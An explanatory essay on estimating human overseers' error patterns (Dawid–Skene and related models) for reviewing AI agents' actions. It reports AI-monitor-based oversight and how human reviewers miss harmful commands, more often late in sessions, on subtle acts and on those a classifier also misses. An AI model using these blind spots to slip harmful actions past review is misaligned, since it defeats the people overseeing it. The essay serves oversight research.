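# Estimating a Human Overseer's Error Patterns from Sparse, Noisy Labels

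## Why and how an overseer's mistakes are modelled

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's outputs or actions, for example as safe or harmful. Companies use these judgements to stop dangerous actions and to train later models, so an overseer's mistakes affect both. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes. Statisticians can estimate how often a judge errs, and in which direction, without knowing the right answers, by studying how several judges agree and disagree about the same items. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. Using it in oversight raises the questions of whether its estimates are reliable when each item has only a few verdicts, and whether an AI system could use them to compensate for its overseer's mistakes.

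A firm might have an AI agent that runs commands, edits files and moves data. A reviewer reads some of these actions and marks each one safe or harmful. An AI monitor, a separate model that reads the same actions, gives each a probability of harm. For a handful of actions, an engineer also replays the command in an isolated copy of the system and traces everything it touched. These are the only actions the firm knows to be safe or harmful. For the other reviewed actions, it has only the reviewer's mark, the monitor's probability and sometimes a colleague's second mark, and it cannot check which is right.

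Human oversight can be even sparser in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors already do most of the review of AI research work at the leading developers, and that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

### Why the right answers are missing

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading an agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors, and that most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to test multi-step behaviour comprehensively. Medicine has had the same problem for decades. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) wanted to train software to recognise tumours on scans, where only a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious region is cancerous. Because biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, developers often rely instead on the opinions of several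 radiologists, who disagree a good deal.

Reviewers can also miss small errors that have serious consequences. This happened in the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), where people read an agent's step-by-step record. A redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A reviewer's confidence therefore can't be used in place of the truth either.

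And some judgements are hard for anyone, including experts. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators read agents' records to decide whether the agent had genuinely verified its work, and their kappa with each other was only 0.29. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training looked for major methodological errors in 40 analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers per analysis. Their average pairwise agreement on a related measure was 0.30.

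Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and concludes that whether an action is "too risky to run unsupervised" has no correct answer. His three reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents and agreed with a kappa of 0.52. They were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict persona, so the result is weak evidence about people. The concern is still sound, because when two reviewers disagree only about how much risk to accept, neither has made a mistake, and a model of mistakes misdescribes them. The firm can reduce the problem by defining "harmful", for example as an action that destroys data, exposes a secret or exceeds what the engineer allowed. A reviewer's label is then correct or incorrect, even if nobody ever checks it.

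The usual remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to ask three and take the majority answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that this treats all raters as equally reliable and statistically independent. If one of the three is an expert and the two novices are misled in the same way, the novices outvote the expert. Giving the expert's vote more weight would help, but the firm would need right answers to identify the expert, and it had few to begin with. Raykar and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

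### The model of 1979

A method for estimating error rates without knowing the true answers came from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered errors in patient records. When several doctors take a history from the same patient and their notes differ, there is no authoritative version to show which doctor is wrong. Dawid and Skene proposed estimating each doctor's error rates and the patients' true answers together, using only the notes.

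Their model has three parts. Every item has a latent label, a true answer that nobody observes. For the firm, this is whether an action is harmful or safe. Each class has a prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to it. Each rater, who may be a person or a program, has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry in row j, column k is the probability that the rater answers k when the true class is j. Each row therefore sums to 1. (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues swap the rows and columns, so their columns sum to 1.)

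Suppose the firm's reviewer has this matrix:

| True label | Marks it harmful | Marks it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With two classes, the diagonal entries are called sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer calls harmful, here 0.60, and specificity is the share of safe actions that the reviewer calls safe, here 0.95. Both values are invented, but measured sensitivities fall both above and below 0.60. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), committees of three raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans they were shown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers who met one dangerous command in the middle of a coding session stopped it only 13.6% of the time.

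The model also has to assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, knowing one rater's mistakes doesn't help predict another's. Among truly harmful actions, for example, a colleague would miss the same share of those the reviewer missed as of those the reviewer caught. Their labels may still agree often because both depend on the same hidden truth, and the model attributes all of their agreement to it.

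These pieces give the probability of the marks on a single action. Write π(k) for the prevalence of class k, and θⱼ(k, y) for the probability that rater j answers y when the truth is k. If raters 1 to J gave the answers y₁ to y_J, then

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

The sum runs over the possible truths because nobody knows which one holds. Conditional independence allows the multiplication inside the sum, and the product includes only the raters who judged the item. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, derives the same expression and matches it to an equation in the 1979 paper.

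Suppose 10% of the actions under review are harmful, and a colleague with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 judges the same actions as the reviewer. Each action can receive one of four combinations of marks.

| Reviewer | Colleague | Harmful, with these marks | Safe, with these marks | Total | Chance that the action is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | 0.0480 | 0.0045 | 0.0525 | 0.91 |
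| harmful | safe | 0.0120 | 0.0405 | 0.0525 | 0.23 |
| safe | harmful | 0.0320 | 0.0855 | 0.1175 | 0.27 |
| safe | safe | 0.0080 | 0.7695 | 0.7775 | 0.01 |

The firm can count how often each pattern occurs without knowing the truth about any action. Fitting the model means searching for the prevalence and matrices that make the observed marks most probable, usually with the iterative EM algorithm from the 1979 paper. By Bayes' rule, each entry in the last column is the "harmful" figure divided by the total.

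Those probabilities can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example in which two of three raters choose class 1, but the model gives that class a probability of only 0.11. Class 1 is rare, with a prevalence of 0.2, and the two raters who chose it also choose it for 40% and 30% of the items in the other class, while the dissenter almost never misses a true case. If the two classes were equally common, the probability would still be only 0.34.

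Researchers still use the model, often with AI in place of human raters. In *ExeCRE* (2026), the raters are candidate programs written by an AI, and their error rates help identify the reliable ones. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the same model to two language models that sort code comments into categories, and starts the estimation from 400 human-labelled examples.

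### What the error rates change

Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are harmful. The reviewer flags 60 of those and misses 40, and also flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. The firm sees 105 flags and concludes that about 10.5% of actions are harmful, which is nearly right only because the misses and false flags happen to almost cancel out. If only 20 of the 1,000 had been harmful, the reviewer would have flagged 12 of them and 49 safe ones, and the firm's estimate would have been about three times the true rate.

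*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula for the case where people check whether a model's answers are correct. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate α and true share θ, the observed share is r = sθ + α(1 − θ). Someone who knows s and α can recover the true share with θ = (r − α) / (s − α). For 61 flags in 1,000, this gives (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the correct share. The correction recovers only the total, so the firm still can't identify which flags were false.

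An agreement score such as kappa doesn't determine how accurate reviewers are, because many different pairs of matrices produce the same score. Two reviewers who both have the matrix above, and who err independently, would agree on 86.65% of actions when a tenth are harmful. Chance alone would give 81.2%, because both mark most actions safe, so their kappa is 0.29. The audit of agents' records also found a kappa of 0.29, but its annotators may have been more or less accurate than these reviewers, who are each right 91.5% of the time.

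Three such reviewers voting by majority would catch 64.8% of harmful actions, compared with 60% for one reviewer, and would wrongly flag only 0.7% of safe ones. Majority voting mostly reduces false alarms, which these reviewers seldom raise. If the firm acted whenever any of the three objected, it would catch 93.6% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 14.3% of safe ones. Choosing sensibly between the two rules requires an estimate of the matrix.

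### The argument in six premises

An AI monitor with such an estimate could discount the reviewer's "safe" labels and take the "harmful" ones seriously. The argument for building one has six premises.

1. An overseer's errors form a stable confusion matrix.
2. Raters' labels are enough to recover that matrix without the truth.
3. Oversight yields enough labels to do so.
4. The raters err independently once the truth is fixed, or a model can capture their dependence.
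5. An AI system that knows the matrix can do better than either it or the overseer would alone.
6. The matrix still holds once the AI system uses it.

The premises are not equally important. A firm can measure the reviewer directly by planting actions it already knows to be harmful or harmless. It then doesn't need to estimate the reviewer's errors without knowing the truth (premise 2) or, for that measurement, to assume independence (premise 4), though it pays for the extra labels. Premises 1, 5 and 6 have no such workaround.

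Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment with its coding agent, Claude Code, which asks the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 14%, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment measured only the top row of the matrix, which covers dangerous commands.

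The evidence goes against premise 1, that an overseer's error rate is stable. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The pooled rate of 13.6% is therefore too low for fresh reviewers and too high for tired ones. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that error rates in radiology also vary with the type of lesion, because some radiologists are better at certain kinds.

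When the true answers are unknown, raters' errors can be estimated only from how often the raters agree, and agreement doesn't prove they are right. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two raters who always give the wrong answer agree perfectly. Multiple ratings of the same item are also scarce. Shi and colleagues paid for three ratings on every item, but the firm's reviewer usually works alone, as does the developer who approves a command.

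Anthropic's counts allow a check of independence, because every planted command has the same true label. If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They stopped 6, compared with 137 (14.6%) of the 937 that it blocked. Six is a small number, but the testers and the classifier seem to have missed some of the same commands. Raykar and colleagues expected similar dependence among radiologists, because nearly all of them give the same label to an advanced and obvious cancer. In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) call the independence assumption debatable but the model very useful in practice.

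Whether an AI system can benefit from the matrix (premise 5) depends on how often the overseer is right where the AI is wrong. This was rare on the planted commands, where even a perfect combination of testers and classifier would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Other tasks leave more room for improvement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence made fact-checking more accurate than relying on either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of just 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues found human committees right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items, so always choosing correctly between them would have scored 78.0% against the AI's 65.3%. The rules they tried for making that choice scored on average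 0.3 points below the better single source. Those rules relied mostly on confidence scores and none used an estimated confusion matrix, so the matrix remains untested there, but the result is a reason not to expect easy gains.

The last premise has the least evidence behind it. When Shi and colleagues gave raters AI help in judging plans for agents, the committees' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind of help and 84.9% with another, while their accuracy on safe plans rose, so both rows of the matrix changed. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies without documented random assignment, so some of the change may come from differences between the participants. A monitor that only reweighted the reviewer's labels afterwards would not change what the reviewer sees, so it might avoid the effect. It would lose that protection if it began to choose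 which actions the reviewer sees, or if the reviewer learned that a "safe" label no longer counted for much.

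## What a confusion matrix says about an overseer and what it leaves out

Premise 1 is that an overseer's errors form a stable confusion matrix, so the error rates from past actions still apply to the next one. In the Dawid–Skene model, a reviewer has the same chance of missing each harmful action, regardless of how hard it is to spot or when in the day it comes up. Other models tighten or relax that assumption, and comparing them shows which facts about an overseer a matrix captures and which it averages away.

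### From one accuracy to a full matrix

The table lists eight models, roughly from least to most flexible, for J raters, N items and K classes. The parameter counts leave out the prevalences. The last column assumes ten reviewers, 1,000 actions and four classes: safe, destroys data, exposes a secret, and exceeds permission. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and softmax turns a list of scores, one for each possible answer, into probabilities.

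| What can vary | Chance that rater j answers y on item i when the truth is k | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accuracy per rater | aⱼ if y = k, otherwise (1 − aⱼ) / (K − 1) | J | 10 |
| One accuracy per rater and class | aⱼ(k) if y = k, otherwise (1 − aⱼ(k)) / (K − 1) | JK | 40 |
| Attention and guessing habit (MACE) | tⱼ + (1 − tⱼ)gⱼ(y) if y = k, otherwise (1 − tⱼ)gⱼ(y) | JK | 40 |
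| Every kind of error (Dawid–Skene) | θⱼ(k, y) | JK(K − 1) | 120 |
| Ability times easiness (GLAD) | σ(αⱼβᵢ) if y = k | J + N | 1,010 |
| Ability minus difficulty (Rasch) | σ(αⱼ − bᵢ) if y = k | J + N | 1,010 |
| Scores for each rater and each item | softmax over y of Aⱼ(k, y) + Bᵢ(k, y) | (J + N)K(K − 1) | 12,120 |
| Errors that depend on D features xᵢ of the item | softmax over y of wⱼ(k, y) · xᵢ | JK(K − 1)D | 2,400 if D = 20 |

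A single accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer when harmful actions are rare. If a tenth of actions are harmful, the reviewer with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.95 is right 91.5% of the time, and a developer who approves everything is right 90% of the time. Their reliabilities (2a − 1) are nearly the same, at 0.83 and 0.80, although the developer never stops anything. Measuring accuracy separately for each class shows the difference, because the developer has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. With two classes, sensitivity and specificity determine the whole confusion matrix.

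Real raters sometimes behave like that developer. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) studied Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label phrases in a text, for example as introducing something new or referring back to something already mentioned. Seven players had confessed to spamming, meaning they answered without regard to the item. The matrix for one of them had 0.92 or more in the "new" column of every row. More than 60% of phrases in a typical text of this kind are new, so a spammer who nearly always answers "new" can score fairly well. The seven had a median accuracy of 0.55. When all the rows of a matrix are the same, the rater's answer multiplies the probability of every possible truth by the same factor and drops out of Bayes' rule. The answer then has no effect on the model's estimate of the truth, so nobody has to remove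 the rater.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) models spamming directly. On each item the rater either gives the true answer, with probability tⱼ, or draws an answer from a fixed habit gⱼ. For the same spammer, Paun and colleagues estimated t at 0.00 and found a habit that put 0.99 on "new". An estimate of t for an overseer would be useful if it measured how often they really look, but with two classes MACE has as many parameters as the matrix and only rewrites it, with t equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the firm's reviewer, t is 0.55 and the habit is to answer "harmful" 11% of the rest of the time. A reviewer who read every action closely and missed the difficult ones could produce the same figures, so 0.55 is not evidence of inattention. This form of MACE also assumes that all classes are equally common, which fits oversight badly when few actions are harmful.

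With more than two classes, the full matrix also shows which wrong labels a person tends to choose. Another Phrase Detectives player, in good standing, recognised 72% of the phrases that describe a property of something and labelled 21% of them "new". A model with one accuracy per class would keep the 72% but spread the remaining 28% evenly over the wrong labels. Which wrong label an overseer chooses can matter more than how often they make mistakes, because a reviewer who mistakes an exposed secret for a breach of permission still stops the action, while one who mistakes it for a safe action lets it through.

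### Items that are harder than others

All the models so far give a rater the same error rates on every item of a class. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), in which error rates also depend on the item's difficulty. Each rater has an ability αⱼ, each item has an easiness βᵢ above zero, and the rater is right with probability σ(αⱼβᵢ). As an item gets harder, βᵢ approaches 0 and every rater's accuracy approaches 50%. A negative ability describes an adversarial rater, who is wrong more often than chance. Fitting GLAD to overseers' records could show that one reviewer made more mistakes than a colleague because they reviewed harder actions.

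GLAD can't describe a competent overseer whom a hard item misleads. If ability α and easiness β are both positive, its probability of a correct label, σ(αβ), never falls below 0.5. The Rasch model, the simplest of the item response models that examiners use to score tests, subtracts difficulty from ability instead, so its probability can fall as low as the data require. An overseer who catches 90% of blatant harmful acts and 30% of subtle ones fits the Rasch model if subtle acts are about 3.0 units harder. GLAD can't give the same person both figures. This matters for oversight because a harmful action can look safer than many safe actions do. Examiners know the right answers, but a firm that borrows the Rasch formula has to infer them along with the abilities and difficulties.

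A reviewer's ability is also hard to separate from the difficulty of the items. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, combine rater expertise, item difficulty and spamming in one model of ratings on a five-point scale. Expertise and easiness enter the model only as a product, so doubling every rater's expertise and halving every item's easiness leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore had to fix part of the scale by assumption. Ability estimates are meaningful only relative to those of raters who judged the same or similar items. When a reviewer works alone, we can't tell whether the reviewer is weak or the batch of actions is hard.

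The number of parameters is another obstacle. A thousand actions with one mark each yield 1,000 labels, fewer than GLAD's 1,010 parameters. Paun and colleagues left their item-difficulty models out of the Phrase Detectives comparison because the data were too sparse, even though half of the phrases had seven or more labels. Lakshminarayanan and Teh save parameters by letting items in one category share a difficulty. For example, all the pages returned for one web search could count as equally hard to rate. A firm could do the same for each type of command, if the actions within a type are about equally hard to judge.

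Ibrahim and colleagues describe the seventh model, which gives each item its own matrix of scores and adds that matrix to the rater's. It could show that a particular action is easy to mistake for a safe one and hard to mistake for anything else. In the four-class example, it needs 12 parameters for each action.

Even that model makes an item harder or easier for all raters alike. *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, by Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, who also worked on GLAD, lists the inability to model interaction effects among the shortcomings of existing methods. A database engineer might stop a destructive query that a network engineer approves, while the network engineer might stop a port from being opened that the database engineer ignores, so no single ability score can rank them. The last model in the table handles such cases by letting each rater's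 errors depend on features of the action, such as the system it touches or whether it deletes anything. An AI monitor could use this model to judge which of an overseer's "safe" marks to doubt, provided that someone has picked features that predict the mistakes.

### The same overseer with a different matrix

Suppose an overseer catches 90% of blatant harmful acts and 30% of subtle ones, and these rates stay fixed. If harmful acts are an even mix of the two kinds, the confusion matrix shows a sensitivity of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. If nine in ten harmful acts become subtle, the sensitivity falls to 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.36.

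A firm that kept using a sensitivity of 0.60 would then misread its data. Take 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a specificity of 0.95 as before. The overseer now flags 36 harmful actions and 45 safe ones. Correcting the flagged share with the old matrix gives (0.081 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.056, so the firm would conclude that 5.6% of actions are harmful when 10% are. Even if it knew the true prevalence, it would put the chance that an action marked "safe" is harmful at 4.5%, when the real figure is 7.0%.

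The mix can shift without anyone intending it. If an automatic filter stops eight of every nine blatant acts and none of the subtle ones, an even mix becomes one blatant act for every nine subtle ones. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers did worse on the commands that the classifier let through, so a tester who saw only those commands would probably have had a lower sensitivity than one who saw every command. Better agents could also shift the mix if they make fewer obvious mistakes.

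One repair is to keep the Dawid–Skene model but treat "blatantly harmful", "subtly harmful" and "safe" as three separate true classes. The overseer's confusion matrix then has a row for each class, with probabilities of answering "harmful" of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05. A change in the mix of cases changes the class prevalences but not the rows. However, the firm has to distinguish blatant from subtle harm without labels that record the difference, since reviewers answer only "safe" or "harmful".

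The firm could also measure the overseer again with planted actions, but the planted set would need the same share of subtle acts as the current stream. The firm is least likely to have found the subtle acts, so it would have to guess that share. A range of guesses would reflect this uncertainty better than a single guess. This overseer's sensitivity must lie between 0.30 and 0.90, and a monitor could check whether its decisions change across that range.

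### How much of the error belongs to the overseer

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling error into parts, in the way that survey researchers split the errors in answers to a questionnaire. A rater's score for giving item i the correct label on occasion t is a sum:

score = μᵢ + dᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

Here μᵢ stands for the item's true label, dᵢ for its difficulty or ambiguity, rⱼ for the rater's lasting tendencies, and eᵢⱼₜ for passing circumstances such as fatigue or distraction. A function like σ then turns the score into a probability of being correct. A confusion matrix describes rⱼ separately for each class, averaging over item difficulty and passing circumstances.

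Chew and colleagues measured the parts using VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later they judged all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were.

If an error is any label that differs from the consensus, a typical annotator erred on about 18% of typical items. An annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average would have erred on about 23% of those items, and a typical annotator would have erred on about 32% of items one standard deviation harder than average. The variance between items was six times the variance between annotators, so an annotator's confusion matrix would have described the smaller source of variation in error rates. Four annotators are too few to measure differences between people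 well, and the consensus is a weak stand-in for the truth.

Fatigue and similar circumstances can matter more in oversight than they did in VariErr. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, and none of the eight models has a term for that decline. A firm could fit one matrix for the start of a session and another for the rest, but this would double the number of parameters.

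*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), offers more support for premise 1. It examined the same four VariErr annotators and found that one chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another chose "contradiction" more often. A classifier given one answer and its explanation identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 answers by one person, it was right 96.4% of the time. People do have lasting habits, but the habits show clearly only across many judgements. The classifier also had access to the wording of the explanations, so its success doesn't establish that error rates are equally stable.

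Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, ran a test closer to oversight. Seven computer science graduate students read harmful requests and the reasoning an AI model wrote before replying, then predicted whether the reply would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe. The test had 60 cases, and an automated judge supplied the true labels. One group first received 100 solved examples, and the other received none.

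| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| With solved examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.290 |
| Without examples | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.502 |

F1 is high only if a student finds most of the safe replies and is usually right when predicting that a reply is safe. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters. The solved examples did not help, and in interviews the students described them as hard to learn from. One guessed that studying all 100 properly would take at least 12 hours. Chan and colleagues suspect that those who did study them picked up misleading cues, such as the length of the reasoning. With three or four people in a group, the small gaps in F1 and accuracy could easily be due to chance.

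Both groups were right about equally often, but the students without examples agreed with each other much more. When there are only two possible answers, two people who disagree can't both be wrong, so higher agreement at equal accuracy means these students made more of their mistakes on the same cases. Neither average accuracy nor a set of separate confusion matrices shows this.

It is also impossible to recover a confusion matrix from these scores without knowing how many of the 60 replies were safe. If 15 were safe, the scores of the group without examples imply that its average member recognised about 58% of safe replies and 85% of unsafe ones. If 20 were safe, the same scores imply 44% and 95%. A firm would correct for those two overseers quite differently. Accuracy alone is even less informative here, because up to three quarters of the cases in the wider data were unsafe, and a student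 who always answered "unsafe" on such a set would be right 75% of the time.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Under every model in the table, a departure from the latent label is an error, even when reviewers differ only in their standards. Suppose 10% of actions destroy data, another 10% expose private data without destroying any, and 80% do neither. Two reviewers regard only destruction as harmful, while a third also regards exposure as harmful. Each applies their own standard perfectly.

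The Dawid–Skene model fits their marks exactly, and the fit is unique up to swapping the names of the two classes. The model assumes that reviewers err independently, so the first two could always agree only if neither ever erred. Their shared answer therefore becomes the latent label. Under this fit, 10% of actions are harmful and the third reviewer wrongly flags one in nine safe actions. An AI monitor using these estimates would discount every warning about exposed private data.

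Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, think that this happens throughout machine learning. They reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and criticise the "noisy sensor" fallacy, the habit of treating annotators as faulty instruments whose biases statistics should remove. They argue that no universal truth exists on questions such as whether a comment is toxic, and that majority voting silences minorities. Their evidence includes a finding that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and research in which changing who sat on a jury changed 14% of toxicity verdicts. They do speak well of versions of the Dawid–Skene statistical model that estimate a spread of labels for each item instead of a single right one.

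Defenders of a latent truth can answer that many questions in oversight are factual. Whether a command deleted the customer records doesn't depend on who is asked, and a replay would settle it. They can also concede that other questions are subjective and still use the method. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that labels can be subjective in sentiment analysis, artistic evaluation and even medical diagnosis. Lakshminarayanan and Teh explicitly assume that a web page has a true relevance rating for a given search.

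A second reply is that a stable pattern of disagreement need not come from differing values. In one version of their framework, Chew and colleagues give each annotator a personal truth by adding to μᵢ a term for how that person reads the item. To test whether a task needs this version, they propose modeling how often each annotator, acting as a judge, accepts each annotator's answers. A single truth is a fair assumption if acceptance varies mostly between items, while personal truths fit better if it varies mostly with who gave the answer and which judges accept whose answers.

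Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr leans towards personal truths, but their figures don't clearly support this. The variance between items was 0.94, compared with 0.02 between the people who gave the answers and 0.23 for pairings of judge and answerer. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strict the judges were, which could reflect a lasting bias as easily as a different view of the truth. The 16 pairings also include four in which people judged their own answers, so some of the 0.23 may reflect people favouring their own reasoning. Chew and colleagues also warn that annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and that experts and novices may disagree because only the experts know the answer.

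Third, people make mistakes even by their own standards. Chew and colleagues counted an error only when annotators later rejected their own answer and explanation, and a typical annotator still erred about 7% of the time. A firm could do the same by showing reviewers their old marks and reasons some weeks later, unsigned and mixed with other people's. Marks they reject were probably slips, while marks they stand by may reflect a different standard. This method misses any mistake the reviewer would make again.

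These replies support the idea that a right answer often exists, but they don't guarantee that the estimated latent label is that answer. If the firm's policy forbids exposing private data, the third reviewer in the example above was right every time and the other two missed half of the harmful actions. The model would still estimate that the third reviewer was the one making errors, and more marks from the same three people would only make that estimate more certain. Checking a few of the disputed actions against the policy would reveal the mistake. The firm could also ask reviewers separately what each action did and whether that was acceptable, and fit a confusion matrix only to the answers about what it did.

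## When error rates can be recovered without knowing the right answers

Premise 2 is that raters' labels are enough to recover an overseer's confusion matrix without knowing the right answers. If too few raters judge each action, several very different matrices fit the labels equally well, however many actions the firm collects. Statisticians call parameters identifiable when unlimited data of the kind collected would be consistent with only one set of values. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, note that nobody can consistently estimate parameters that lack this property, so the question of identifiability comes before the choice of algorithm. The theory assumes unlimited labels and raters who all judge the same actions, which real oversight seldom provides.

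### Two raters are too few

If M raters each mark every action safe or harmful, an action can receive any of 2^M patterns of marks. The shares of these patterns sum to 1, so the firm observes 2^M − 1 independent frequencies. The Dawid–Skene model has 2M + 1 unknowns, namely a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, plus the prevalence of harm.

| Raters | Observed frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
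| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

A model usually needs at least one observed frequency for each unknown. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, apply the same rule to diagnostic tests, because epidemiologists often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one.

With two raters, there are two more unknowns than independent equations. Suppose a human and an AI judge items, half of which are harmful, and each rater is equally accurate on harmful and harmless items. They agree on 74% of items. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), since they must both be right or both be wrong. Accuracies of 90% and 80% give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. So do 98% and 75% (0.735 + 0.005), and so do 100% and 74%. The accuracies in each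 pair can also be swapped, so either the human or the AI could be the one who never errs. The rest of the data doesn't help, because both raters call half the items harmful whatever their accuracy. More labels would only make the estimate of the 74% agreement rate more precise.

The problem is just as bad when harm is rare. The reviewer and colleague from the earlier example agree in flagging 5.25% of actions, the reviewer alone flags another 5.25%, and the colleague alone flags 11.75%. The values in each of the four rows below produce exactly those frequencies.

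| Explanation | Prevalence | Reviewer's sensitivity | Reviewer's specificity | Colleague's sensitivity | Colleague's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original values | 10% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The colleague never errs | 17% | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| The reviewer never errs | 10.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Neither ever flags a safe action | 34% | 0.31 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

A firm chooses the second row, perhaps without noticing, whenever it scores one rater against another and treats the other as correct. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) warned that researchers exaggerate a computer's errors when they compare its diagnoses with a physician's and assume the physician is right. A firm that scores its reviewer against a strong AI model makes the same mistake with the roles reversed, which in this example would raise the reviewer's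 apparent miss rate from 40% to 69%.

The last row shows that a slightly false assumption can produce a large error. Assuming that neither rater raises false alarms removes two unknowns, so the two raters' marks determine a unique solution. But the reviewer's false-alarm rate is actually 5% and the colleague's is 10%, so the firm would conclude that 34% of actions are harmful when 10% are.

### What a third rater adds

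A third rater can settle which pair of accuracies is right, even if that rater is less accurate than the other two. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) uses a formula that requires only the rates at which pairs of raters agree. The formula is based on each rater's reliability, θ = 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, so reliability is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. With balanced classes and equal accuracy on both, two raters agree with probability (1 + θ₁θ₂) / 2. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of their reliabilities. An agreement rate of 74% gives a product of 0.48, which is 0.8 × 0.6, 0.96 × 0.5 or 1 × 0.48 for the three pairs of accuracies above.

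Now add a third rater who is right 70% of the time, a reliability of 0.4, to a human with 0.8 and an AI with 0.6. The human and the AI still agree on 74% of items, the human and the third rater on 66%, and the AI and the third rater on 62%. These rates give the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the human, and dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels the other raters:

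θ₁² = (θ₁θ₂ × θ₁θ₃) / θ₂θ₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The human's reliability is √0.64 = 0.8, an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give 0.6 and 0.4 for the others.

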